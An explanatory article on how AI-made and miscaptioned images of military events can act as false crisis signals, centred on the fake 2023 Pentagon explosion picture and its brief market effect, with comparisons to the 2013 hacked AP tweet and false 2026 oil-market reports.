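# Deepfakes of military events and the risk of false crisis signals

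## How a fabricated image becomes a false crisis signal

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for a record of something real. Deepfakes of military events show attacks, explosions, troop movements or commanders giving orders. Such a fake can act as a false crisis signal, a report or image that wrongly indicates to decision-makers that an attack or other grave military event has happened or is about to happen. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in May 2023 is the best-known early example.

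Most deepfakes do their damage slowly. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe may swing an election, but reporters and voters usually have days to examine it. People who see a fake picture of smoke over a military headquarters have only a few minutes. A trader who waits for confirmation may sell at a worse price, and an officer who waits may lose the chance to respond if the attack is real, so people act before anyone can check. Yet the picture is easier to refute than most fakes, because anyone nearby can see that the building is still standing. The risk depends on how much time passes between the first posting and the refutation, and on whether people do anything irreversible in that time.

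The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted intimate videos in which software had replaced the original faces with other people's. Academic usage has stayed close to that origin. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, examined 659 papers that define the term, 95.3% of which used it to mean the transfer of one person's identity onto another. A fabricated image of an explosion fits that usage poorly because it transfers no one's identity. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, define the word more broadly, as media that AI has materially helped to make and that can create a "credible false impression about who did what, when, or where".

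A false crisis signal need not involve AI. Someone can present genuine or video-game footage as showing an unrelated event, for example by captioning an old warehouse fire with the name of a newly bombed city. Such miscaptioned footage costs nothing to produce and contains no traces of AI for detection software to find. People can also make the opposite error and reject genuine evidence. Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains when public awareness of fakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

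### Three kinds of fake

Some fakes, such as the Pentagon picture, show an event that never happened. A single fact from the scene is enough to refute them, for example that the building is intact or that the fire brigade has had no call.

False footage of a real event is harder to deal with. When both governments have confirmed a strike, a journalist who checks whether it happened will find that it did, and the fabricated video then seems verified even though nobody has checked the footage itself. One example is a fabricated video of the Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025. Such a video may not start a crisis, but it can change what people believe about the weapon, the target or the number of dead, and those beliefs affect how a government responds.

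The quickest way to refute a fabricated video of a leader or commander making a statement is for that person to deny it, since there is no site to inspect. The person must be alive, free and able to reach an audience. The denial will usually be on video too, so viewers may suspect that it is also fake.

Gazis and colleagues sort fakes into identity substitution, event fabrication and contextual distortion, and they count fake statements as event fabrication. That makes sense for people who build detection software, but sorting fakes by what would refute them is more useful to someone who has to decide within minutes whether to believe a clip.

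### What a fake might be for

The most complete list of motives comes from Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a policy brief from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They name eight purposes that a deepfake could serve in a conflict:

- legitimizing a war or an uprising, for example with a recording that "reveals" an enemy's plan to invade (their precedent is 1939, when SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany)
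- falsifying orders, as in the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms
- sowing confusion, either among soldiers who no longer know which orders to trust or among defenders who see a picture of enemy troops raising a flag in their city
- dividing the ranks, with clips of commanders laughing at the dead or calling the war lost
- undermining popular support, with footage of troops looting or abusing civilians
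- polarizing societies, with invented scenes of racist police violence
- dividing allies, with clips of a leader sneering at an ally's casualties (the KGB once leaked forged American reports that called for using nuclear weapons on NATO territory)
- discrediting leaders, with callous or racist remarks they never made

Fakes used to create a pretext for war, issue false orders or cause sudden confusion on a battlefield can bring a reaction the same day. The other uses on the list are meant to influence opinion over weeks or months, and matter less for false crisis signals. The list also predates the Pentagon picture by four months and covers only fakes with a military or political aim, so it omits those made to move a market and hoaxes made for attention.

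Byman and colleagues did not expect most deepfakes to work, and they call influence operations hit or miss. They thought the greatest immediate danger came from states with considerable technical capacity, such as Russia, or the money to hire it. They expected smaller states, armed groups and individuals to follow as the technology became cheaper, which it since has.

### How the generators work and what they cost

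Most image and video generators in 2026 are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures until little else remains, and the model learns to remove it step by step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description or a sample photograph. Video models do this for a whole sequence of frames. They now mostly use transformers, the network design behind chatbots, and *OmniNFT* (2026) links that design to substantial gains in visual fidelity and physical plausibility. The main earlier video models produced only pictures, as *Vorch-Human* (2026) recounts, and any speech or other sound had to come from a separate model. Voice cloning can work differently. The model described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) turns text into a string of compressed sound codes,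 at fifteen frames per second, and a decoder converts the codes into speech. A sample of the speaker's voice, or a short numerical summary of it, steers the codes toward that voice.

In 2023, the system Byman and colleagues used as their example needed a 15-to-20-minute video of an actor, a headshot and an audio recording of the target, several hours of training, and a computer cluster that might cost up to $10,000. Users can now generate a video by typing a sentence. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips from Google's Gemini Omni Flash and a 30% cut from its Google Cloud price of $0.10 per second of video, which brings a full clip to about a dollar. Built-in sound is now standard and clips usually run 15 to 30 seconds, according to *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a digest of a November ranking. One of the top three models in that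 ranking is open-weight, so anyone may download it and run it without the maker's involvement, though doing so still takes serious hardware. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) needed 3 to 33 minutes on one data-centre processor to generate each five-second clip with the open models they tried. Voices need far less hardware. The model of Clark and colleagues runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, after training on reference clips of one second to one minute.

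### From making to correction

A fake that becomes a false crisis signal passes through five stages: someone makes it, someone posts it, others spread it, an audience reacts, and a correction follows.

Low prices and short waiting times help the faker most when making a clip. A person can now fabricate footage of a strike while the first real reports of it are still coming in. The obstacles are mostly the rules of the companies that sell these tools. Shykula and colleagues left official statements out of their commercial clips because the platforms' terms restricted them. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google promised a watermark in every video (a hidden signal that software can later detect) and withheld the ability to edit speech in existing footage. A watermark does not stop anyone from making a clip, though it may shorten the check afterwards. Company rules do not bind someone who runs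 an open-weight model on a private machine.

Posting an image is free and involves no editor. Gazis and colleagues point to social platforms' recommendation systems, which can spread a striking picture far beyond the poster's followers. But a fake is unlikely to reach a trading floor or a ministry unless a large account or news outlet shares it. Platforms would do best to remove it before then, while few people have seen it, but that is also when they have the least reason to look at it.

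An amplifier is an account or outlet with a large or trusted audience that passes on a false report. Much depends on the person running it, who usually has only the clip to go by and often cannot tell by looking whether it is real. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos to 87 untrained viewers, who judged 60% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For videos generated from text alone, the figure fell to 43%. That figure comes from only six clips, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the results for talking heads are similar. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, viewers watched videos of people speaking with the sound off and recognised 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones. Scenes without people may be no easier. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that the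 eye movements of 40 viewers did not differ between real and generated footage.

People who overestimate their ability to spot fakes may do the most to spread them. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that overconfidence in telling AI video from real video was associated with a greater intention to share. The experiment used clips about health, the environment and entertainment, so extending the finding to war footage is a plausible guess. Byman and colleagues warn that while careful analysts take time to verify a video, less careful ones provide the analysis instead, and the fake gains believers. Once a claim seems to be everywhere, people take its spread as proof. A rule against relying on a single source can stop a fake here. A daytime explosion at a large public building ought to produce dozens of pictures from different angles within minutes, so if only one exists, that is a strong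 reason to hold back.

The reaction depends on who is looking, because each audience has its own way of checking:

- Traders look at news terminals and at the price. The price is a treacherous guide, since a fall that the fake itself has caused looks like confirmation that others know something.
- Members of the public mostly go by who shared the clip. They can't telephone a military base, and a wrong belief costs most of them little, unless it sends them into flight or into the street.
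- Officials can call the place in question or ask their own intelligence services. This works well for a building in their own capital and badly for one in a hostile country. Their intelligence may also draw on the same posts: *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) cites earlier research in which citizens' material flows back to the authorities and complicates the picture for professional analysts.
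- Warning staff work with an early warning system, the satellites, radars and command posts with which a state looks for incoming missiles. A picture on a social network puts no missile track on a radar screen. It could still influence how a tired officer, or the leader that officer briefs, reads an ambiguous one.

Byman and colleagues also suggest that armies prepare verification codes that reach soldiers by a separate route from the order itself, so that a convincing voice or face is not enough to move troops. These checks take time, and soldiers who have learned to distrust video may also hesitate over a genuine order.

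Fakers also have an advantage when others try to correct the record, because making a fake takes fewer resources than authenticating a real recording, as Gazis and colleagues note. A denial can also spread the false claim to people who had never heard it. Byman and colleagues give a Cold War example. American intelligence sent forged letters from the East German trade ministry to several of the ministry's foreign customers, saying that the country could no longer accept orders. The East Germans did not know who had received one, so they had to write to every customer, and the explanation damaged their standing with customers the forgery had never reached.

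Corrections work fastest when they come from the organization the fake concerns and outsiders can confirm them. A fire department that reports no fire at a building in plain view meets both conditions. A government that denies a strike on a closed military site meets only the first, and in wartime it may have reasons to lie. Timing also matters because some responses to a fake can't be reversed. Share prices can recover within minutes of a convincing denial, but a commander can't recall a missile already fired in response to an attack that never happened.

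## The false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, May 2023

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large white building spread across Twitter (now X) with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion. Share prices in New York dipped for a few minutes and then recovered, and the local fire department denied the report shortly before 10:30 a.m. A Bloomberg News story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral*, called the picture "possibly the first instance of an AI-generated image moving the market".

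### From Facebook to the trading accounts

According to that story, the picture first appeared on Facebook, on an account that also posted material about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The time of that post is unclear. At about 8:42 a.m. Eastern time, a verified Twitter account that described itself as a news organization posted the picture with a caption that got the Pentagon's location wrong. ABC News could not confirm that this was the first tweet (Saliba, 2023, *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*). The Washington Post, the tracking firm Alethea and others later traced the earliest confirmed tweet to @CBKNEWS121, a verified account that mixed QAnon references with praise for Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin (Menn, *Viral Pentagon explosion hoax took off from pro-Russian accounts*). These two Twitter accounts may well be the same. WSB-TV (2023) instead named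 OSINTdefender, an account that posts about conflicts, as the original source, but it was probably just an early account with a large following.

Little seems to have happened for more than an hour. The stock market opened at 9:30, and the picture began to spread widely soon afterwards, according to MarketBeat's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023), a copy of the Associated Press fact check. Prices still showed no obvious reaction. Then, shortly after ten, accounts that traders follow began to post it:

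- At 10:06, @Deltaone, which posts market headlines under the name Walter Bloomberg, shared the report. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (2023) took this time from the news site Insider. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, began to fall in the same minute.
- At 10:09, other accounts sent two tweets that drew over half a million views within hours, according to Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023).
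- By 10:10 the Dow had lost about 80 points. The broader S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies, was back above Friday's close by 10:11, and the Dow had fully recovered by 10:13. These times come from CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023).
- Just before 10:30, Arlington County's fire department tweeted a denial on behalf of itself and the Pentagon's own police, the Pentagon Force Protection Agency. Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, gives the time.

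Bloomberg Feed, an account with a blue check mark and no connection with Bloomberg News, got the most attention afterwards. It announced a "large explosion near the Pentagon complex" and labelled this an initial report. The financial site ZeroHedge also posted the picture. So did the cryptocurrency account WhaleChart, whose tweet drew more than 500,000 views, according to Hurst's *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter*.

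RT, the Russian state-controlled broadcaster, told its more than three million Twitter followers that there were "reports of an explosion near the Pentagon". India's Republic TV then aired the picture, citing RT. *Indian Media Fall For Hoax Post Claiming Explosion At Pentagon* (Chowdhury, 2023) lists four more Indian outlets that ran the claim: Zee News, Times Now Navbharat, News18 MP and First India News. Chowdhury found no credible report of an explosion from any American news outlet, although several had reporters inside the building.

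Republic TV withdrew its report and said that RT had deleted the post it relied on. It is unclear how long RT took to delete the post. Snopes (2023) reported that it took minutes, while Gizmodo (2023) reported that the post stayed up for hours and that more than 38,000 people saw it. RT told the Associated Press that it had made the public aware of "reports circulating" and corrected them after checking. This is a weak defence, because RT's own post helped spread the reports.

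A Pentagon spokesman also said in a statement that "this was a false report and the Pentagon was not attacked today", according to VOA's *Online Fake Pentagon Explosion Rocks Markets*. A duty officer told Bloomberg by email that there had been no incidents that morning.

### The part played by paid verification

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a blue check mark meant that the company had confirmed who ran an account. By May 2023 anyone with a confirmed phone number could buy one for $8 a month (Oremus, Harwell and Armus, 2023, *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*). Musk had also laid off a team that fact-checked viral trends. Businesses could buy a gold check instead, and the real Bloomberg had one. Readers could have used the colour to spot the account impersonating Bloomberg, but only if they knew what a gold check was, as the deepfake specialist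 Henry Ajder pointed out in inews' *AI 'Pentagon blast' image shows we are not prepared for deepfakes* (2023). A gold check did not guarantee accuracy either, since RT had one.

Musk argued that the fee made fake accounts more expensive to run. That may deter someone who needs ten thousand accounts, but Bloomberg Feed was a single account, and $8 is very little to pay for a badge that many people still associated with an identity check.

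The effect of the badges is harder to determine. Cyabra, a firm that analyses social media, counted roughly 3,785 accounts that mentioned the false claims. Dozens were verified, and they did not appear to be coordinated. One of its engineers told ABC News that the check mark "may well have contributed" to the spread. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing similar posts with and without a badge. RT had built its audience long before anyone could buy a check mark, and Republic TV cited RT, not the false Bloomberg account. Paid verification probably mattered most for that account, Bloomberg Feed, because its name and badge together made it look like a service that traders rely on.

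Twitter suspended the Bloomberg Feed account the same morning and labelled other copies of the picture as manipulated media. Facebook put a "false information" label on the original post and blocked access to it.

### How far the market fell

Published figures for the fall in the S&P 500 range from less than 0.2% to about 0.7%, mostly because sources measured different things over different periods.

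CNN reported the index at 0.02% above Friday's close at 10:06 and 0.15% below it at 10:09, a fall of 0.17 percentage points. Insider measured from the @Deltaone post and found the market down 0.26% by 10:10. The French news agency AFP, in a report carried by VOA, gave a fall of 0.29% from Friday's close. Bloomberg reported a rounded drop of 0.3% to what was then the day's low. These figures are consistent if the index reached its low at about 10:10, between CNN's readings at 10:09 and 10:11. The Dow's fall was similar, at 80 points on an index a little above 33,000, or about a quarter of one percent.

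The outlying figure comes from a broker, XTB, whose *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets* (2023) reported that its US500 price fell 30 points, or about 0.7%, to 4,180. US500 is a product XTB offers its customers. Its price follows the S&P 500 but can move further than the index in a fast-moving market.

Reports also differ on how long the dip lasted. It lasted five minutes for the S&P 500 and seven for the Dow according to CNN's times, and ten minutes according to AFP. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the fall took place over 30 minutes, which the minute-by-minute figures contradict.

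Converting the percentages into dollars requires the total value of the companies in the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q1 2023 Buybacks Again Tick up, As Sector Expenditures Shift* (2023) put it at $34,342 billion on 31 March 2023. The index rose 1.46% in April, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes April 2023* (2023), and Khan (2023) recorded a further gain of 0.2% in May. The estimate for late May is therefore:

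$34,342 billion × 1.0146 × 1.002 ≈ $34,900 billion, or roughly $35 trillion.

| Source | Measurement | Fall | Value on $35 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | S&P 500, 10:06 to 10:09 | 0.17% | $60 billion |
| Insider, in The Independent | market, 10:06 to 10:10 | 0.26% | $91 billion |
| AFP, in VOA | low point against Friday's close | 0.29% | $102 billion |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | drop to the session low | 0.3% | $105 billion |
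| XTB | broker's own US500 price | 0.7% | $250 billion |

None of these comes near the $500 billion loss that people often cite. A loss that large would have required a drop of 1.4%, or about 60 points.

The $500 billion figure appears to come from a tweet by The Kobeissi Letter, a markets newsletter, which said that a 30-point fall in the S&P 500 had caused a "$500 billion market cap swing". Thirty points was worth only half that. "Swing" may have meant the fall and the recovery combined, which would add up to about $500 billion of movement. If so, later writers misreported the combined movement as a loss. *TheStreet* ran the headline "S&P Sheds $500 Billion from Fake Pentagon Explosion", which *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) still cites. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* opens with $500 billion in "stock market losses within minutes".

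Even $105 billion overstates the harm, because it values every share in the index at the lowest price, including the vast majority that nobody sold in those minutes. Someone who sold at the bottom lost about 0.3%, and the buyer gained that amount a few minutes later. Snopes rejected the claim of a massive hit within days, but this had little effect. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the drop a crash and puts the losses in the millions of dollars.

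### What the timing can and cannot prove

There is fairly good evidence that the false report caused the fall. The fall began in the minute that a widely followed market account posted the claim and ended within minutes, as doubts about the picture spread. Gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose at the same time, as they often do when frightened investors move money somewhere safer. Patrick O'Hare of the research firm Briefing.com told AFP that the dip was "likely related" to the fake news.

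But the only evidence that the picture caused the dip is still that the two coincided. Shares move by a quarter of one percent on many mornings for no identifiable reason, and investors were already nervous that day because Congress and the White House were deadlocked over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on government borrowing, and some feared a default. Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*, noted that the yield on one-month Treasury bills had reached a record 5.9%. Settling the question would require matching individual trading firms' orders with the headlines their systems had just received, and no such study has appeared. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of image generators, appropriately describes the picture only as "coinciding with" a brief dip.

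The timestamps are more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying one. The two tweets posted at 10:09 drew a huge audience, but the fall had already begun at 10:06. The 8:42 tweet was too early to be the immediate trigger, although it may have supplied the picture to accounts that posted it later.

The official denial did not cause the market's recovery, because the S&P 500 had recovered about a quarter of an hour before the fire department's tweet. The Irish Times' *Investors must beware deepfake market manipulation* (2023) reverses this order, reporting that the authorities flooded social media with denials, RT admitted that the image was AI-generated, and "markets then rebounded". Traders may have read the doubts that people were already posting, or noticed that no major news agency had confirmed the story. Some may have seen a low price and bought.

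### How people recognized the fake

Nick Waters, a researcher at Bellingcat, which investigates events using public evidence, was among the first to explain what was wrong with the picture. He told Twitter users to look at the front of the building and at how the fence melted into the crowd barriers. In the same tweet, he pointed out that there were no other images or videos and that nobody was posting as a first-hand witness.

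Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found other flaws. Grass and concrete faded into each other, and a black pole stuck out of the pavement but was also part of the fence. ABC News noticed a streetlamp that was both in front of a metal barrier and behind it. Farid told CNN that structural mistakes in the building and fence pointed to an image generator, because adding smoke to a real photograph would have left both intact. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, found irregular windows on the first and second floors. According to 9News, the laboratory's detection software indicated that the picture may have come from a generative model, though this result is too tentative to have settled the question by itself.

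Anyone who knew the Pentagon could tell that the picture was false. The building in it was too tall and looked nothing like the real one, as the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon explosion that wasn’t shows perils of polluted information ecosystem* (2023) noted. Carla Babb, a Voice of America correspondent, tweeted that people inside the Pentagon had "absolutely no idea about any explosion".

Some of these checks would be less useful against a newer fake. Fences that melt into barriers were typical of image generators in 2023, but a newer model could produce a convincing Pentagon. Ajder warned at the time that someone could produce 200 pictures of the same fire from different angles, which would weaken the argument that a real fire would have been photographed more than once. A reporter who looked out of the window and saw no smoke could still refute them.

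### Who made it, and why

Nobody has publicly identified who made the picture. It has been traced only as far back as the Facebook account, whose owner may have found it elsewhere. The program that generated it is also unknown. The visible errors and expert opinion make a strong case that it was AI-generated, but no maker has confessed and no original file has been found.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, sent a written briefing to state and local law enforcement the same day. No police force or financial regulator appears to have announced charges or published findings since.

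Many observers suspected that someone was trying to make money from the dip. A trader who had bet on a fall could have closed the bet at a profit within four minutes. The timing makes this less likely, because the picture was on Twitter for more than an hour before the market moved, and whoever posted it first could hardly have known when, or whether, a large financial account would pick it up. Someone who controlled one of the later accounts would have been better able to time a trade. Some have suspected a state operation because the first confirmed Twitter account had pro-Russian leanings, but that is weak evidence, and Cyabra saw no sign of coordination. The picture could equally have been a prank, or a bid for attention from an account that posted sensational claims every day.

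Fake pictures of an explosion at the White House appeared soon after the Pentagon picture, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon*. The next day a Facebook user posted a video that used the Pentagon picture under the misspelled headline "America and Pentahon under attack!!". Less than a minute in, the narrator admitted that it was a joke.

### A warning or a reassurance

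Jim Reid, head of global economics and thematic research at Deutsche Bank, warned clients after the episode that such fakes could become a growing problem as the pictures improved. Ajder agreed, and added that an explosion in a Ukrainian village may be harder to check on the ground than one at the Pentagon. The legal scholar Tom Lin, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, fears that automated trading creates threats that are "too fast to stop" and "too opaque to understand".

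Others were calmer. Pladson's *AI*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quotes Nir Vulkan, a professor of business economics at Oxford, as saying that markets have always reacted to rumours and usually correct themselves once the truth comes out. A false report of explosions at the White House had already moved the same market in 2013, without any picture.

Vulkan also disagreed with Adam Kobeissi, editor of The Kobeissi Letter, about the role of algorithms. Kobeissi blamed high-frequency programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Vulkan replied that such programs trade relatively little money. Most of the large sums are in slower funds that hold positions for perhaps weeks, and their algorithms would not sell because of a dip that was gone by the end of the day. The small size of the fall fits this view. O'Hare similarly thought the decline was much too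 small for news as terrible as an attack on the Pentagon. Either most traders did not believe the report or most of the money never reacted to it. By noon the S&P 500 was slightly up on the day, according to the New York Post's *AI-generated photo of fake Pentagon explosion sparks brief stock selloff* (2023).

The calmer reading fits the evidence from that morning better, and the market's recovery before any official denial strengthens it. But that conclusion applies to a crude picture of a famous building, on a clear weekday, in a city full of reporters. Ajder's example of a village has none of those advantages. Traders could also reverse their mistake within minutes.

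In June, the Financial Times article *Computer-driven trading firms fret over risks AI poses to their profits* (Steer and Fletcher, 2023) reported growing concern among hedge funds and other computer-driven traders. BeInCrypto described several responses. Some firms were changing their algorithms to check a story against other sources before trading on it. Others were turning to services that combine many news reports into a single score for how good or bad the news is, which reduces the effect of one false item. A further group traded on longer trends and paid less attention to sudden moves.

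The site named no firms and gave no results, so it is hard to tell how many did any of this or whether it worked. Its main expert, Peter Hafez, works for RavenPack, which sells news data to such firms and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Hafez identified a problem that cross-checking may not solve. Besides fake images that deceive a journalist, firms have to worry about "reports of fake images that fool the algorithm itself". A program that counts alarming words can find "Pentagon" and "explosion" in the fire department's denial as easily as in the original hoax. Cross-checking also takes time, which matters most to firms that rely on trading a few milliseconds ahead of others.

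## False reports that moved markets without AI, 2013 and 2026

In April 2013 a false sentence with no picture pushed American share prices down about three times as far as the Pentagon picture did ten years later. In 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, two more false reports without deepfakes moved the price of oil by several percent. These three cases give some idea of what a fabricated image adds to a false report.

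### The hacked Associated Press account, April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) puts the tweet at 1:07:50 p.m. Eastern time. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker collective, later claimed responsibility. Users retweeted the message 4,000 times in under five minutes, according to R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015).

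The Dow fell from 14,699 to 14,555, or about 1%, by the figures in International Business Times. R&D World gives the drop as 143.5 points. The S&P 500 fell 0.93%, and the loss that writers usually quote comes from multiplying that percentage by the total value of the index:

$14.6 trillion × 0.0093 ≈ $135.8 billion.

The published figure is $136.5 billion, which International Business Times took from Reuters. Rounding presumably explains the small gap. Like the dollar figures for the Pentagon picture, the published figure overstates what investors lost.

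Baldauf and Mollner followed the episode second by second on the Toronto Stock Exchange, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 0.95% in just over two minutes. On the exchange, 489 securities fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not change. Bank shares tended to fall, while mining shares tended to rise.

At 1:10:02 an Associated Press reporter, Sam Hananel, tweeted that the agency had been hacked. Four seconds later a White House correspondent, Evan McMorris-Santoro, wrote from the White House basement that the account seemed to be hacked. The fund then recovered as fast as it had fallen. The 2013 recovery came after these statements from two people in a position to know, whereas in 2023 prices recovered before any official denial.

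### Who sold first

Commentators disagreed about whether computers or people began the fall, and they offered three explanations.

In the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) blamed the sell-off on a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". A programmer told Rogow that any computer science graduate could have written such a program in less than a day, so it need not have belonged to a large firm. Once the program had sold enough, faster firms that trade on momentum would have started selling too. Rogow presented this account as established, but regulators had not identified the firm behind the program.

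Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people had made the first trades. In *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), he said that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. Most also respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. He said the programs joined in large numbers once the selling had started, and 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

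The third explanation came from an unnamed person at an algorithmic trading firm, who said that the computers had mostly cancelled orders and had not started the selling (CNBC, quoted by the think tank ITIF, 2013). If traders withdraw the highest standing offers to buy, even a small sale has to go through at a lower price, so the market can drop steeply with few people selling.

The Toronto data support part of this. They show that fast traders withdrew, but only briefly, and they do not identify the first seller. Baldauf and Mollner compared brokers whose clients traded fast with brokers whose clients traded slowly, allowing for how much each normally traded. In the first moments after the tweet, a faster broker's standing offers traded 11.55 fewer lots per second (a lot is usually 100 shares), because fast traders had cancelled their out-of-date offers and left slower traders to buy at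 prices that were already too high. Over the next two minutes, the faster broker's offers traded 46.29 more lots per second, because its clients were the first to post offers at the new, lower prices.

Hunsader's 15-second gap is the best evidence on that point. It is long for a program and about right for a person who reads a tweet, hesitates and sells, though a slow program at a small firm could have taken as long. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford conclude in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. Whether people or programs sold, the text was enough to move the market, and a program that searches for keywords would have ignored a picture.

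### The energy secretary's tanker post, March 2026

By 10 March 2026 the war had almost stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. At 1:02 p.m. Eastern time, the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted a false claim that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. The claim was good news, so it was not strictly a false crisis signal, but traders had to judge it in the same way and just as fast.

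The post disappeared within minutes according to AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker* (2026), and within about half an hour according to Al Jazeera's *White House denies US military escorted tanker in Hormuz after deleted post* (2026). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then denied that any escort had taken place. The Energy Department told AFP that its staff had "incorrectly captioned" a video clip. That makes the post a case of miscaptioned footage, although the text alone made the claim. Two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026), Wright took "full ownership" of what he called a miscommunication in his department. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused American officials of posting fake news to manipulate markets, but offered no evidence that the error was deliberate.

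West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American grade of crude oil, fell as much as 19% that day. The price had been falling since the night before, although Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, attributes the plunge to Wright's post. Argus Media's *Crude futures drop below $90/bl* (2026) shows WTI down 11% at one point in early Asian trading, long before the post. Donald Trump had told CBS on Monday that the war was "very complete", and a Kremlin aide said that Trump and Vladimir Putin had discussed proposals for a quick settlement. Washington was also considering lighter sanctions on Russian oil and a release of emergency stocks.

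Reuters' *Oil prices sink 13% as Trump predicts Iran war end* (2026) gives a price from four minutes before the post. The low comes from Financial News (2026), a South Korean outlet relaying the Wall Street Journal. The later prices come from Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) and Business Recorder's *Oil dives, settles down 11% after Trump predicts Middle East de-escalation* (2026).

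| Moment (Eastern time) | WTI, per barrel | Change from Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's close | $94.77 | |
| Low in early Asian trading | $84.43 | −11% |
| 12:58 p.m., four minutes before the post | $82.53 | −12.9% |
| Low after the post | $76.73 | −19% |
| 1:40 p.m. | about $81 | −14% |
| Tuesday's close | $83.45 | −11.9% |

WTI fell from $82.53 just before the post to $76.73 after it, a drop of $5.80, or 7%. That is about a third of the day's greatest fall of $18.04. The post may have caused slightly less than the full $5.80, since other news was still reaching traders. WTI had recovered about three-quarters of the drop by 1:40 p.m. and closed 92 cents above its 12:58 price.

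The post therefore cannot explain the 12% loss at the close, which Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) linked to mixed official messages about escorts. Business Recorder described the post's effect more accurately, writing that prices "temporarily sank lower" after it. Another widely repeated figure, $84 million lost in ten minutes, is the fall in market value of one fund tied to oil futures, not the loss across the whole oil market.

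Traders had some reason to believe the post, since it came from a cabinet member's real account and Trump had promised a week earlier that the Navy would escort tankers if necessary. They also had reason to doubt it, because General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said at a Pentagon briefing that same day that the military was only starting to look at whether escorts were feasible. A trader who remembered the briefing might still have assumed that Wright had newer information.

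### The Fars report of a missile strike, May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the Iranian news agency Fars, which has links to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that two missiles had hit an American warship near Jask, an Iranian port by the southern entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, jumped more than 5% to $113.78 a barrel, according to International Business Times UK's *Oil Prices Spike 5% After Iran Claims Missile Strike on US Vessel*. US Central Command replied on X that "no US Navy ships have been struck". By mid-afternoon GMT, Brent was up only about 2.5%.

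Iranian officials also gave differing accounts. A senior official told Reuters that Iranian forces had fired a warning shot at an American warship and that it was unclear whether they had damaged it.

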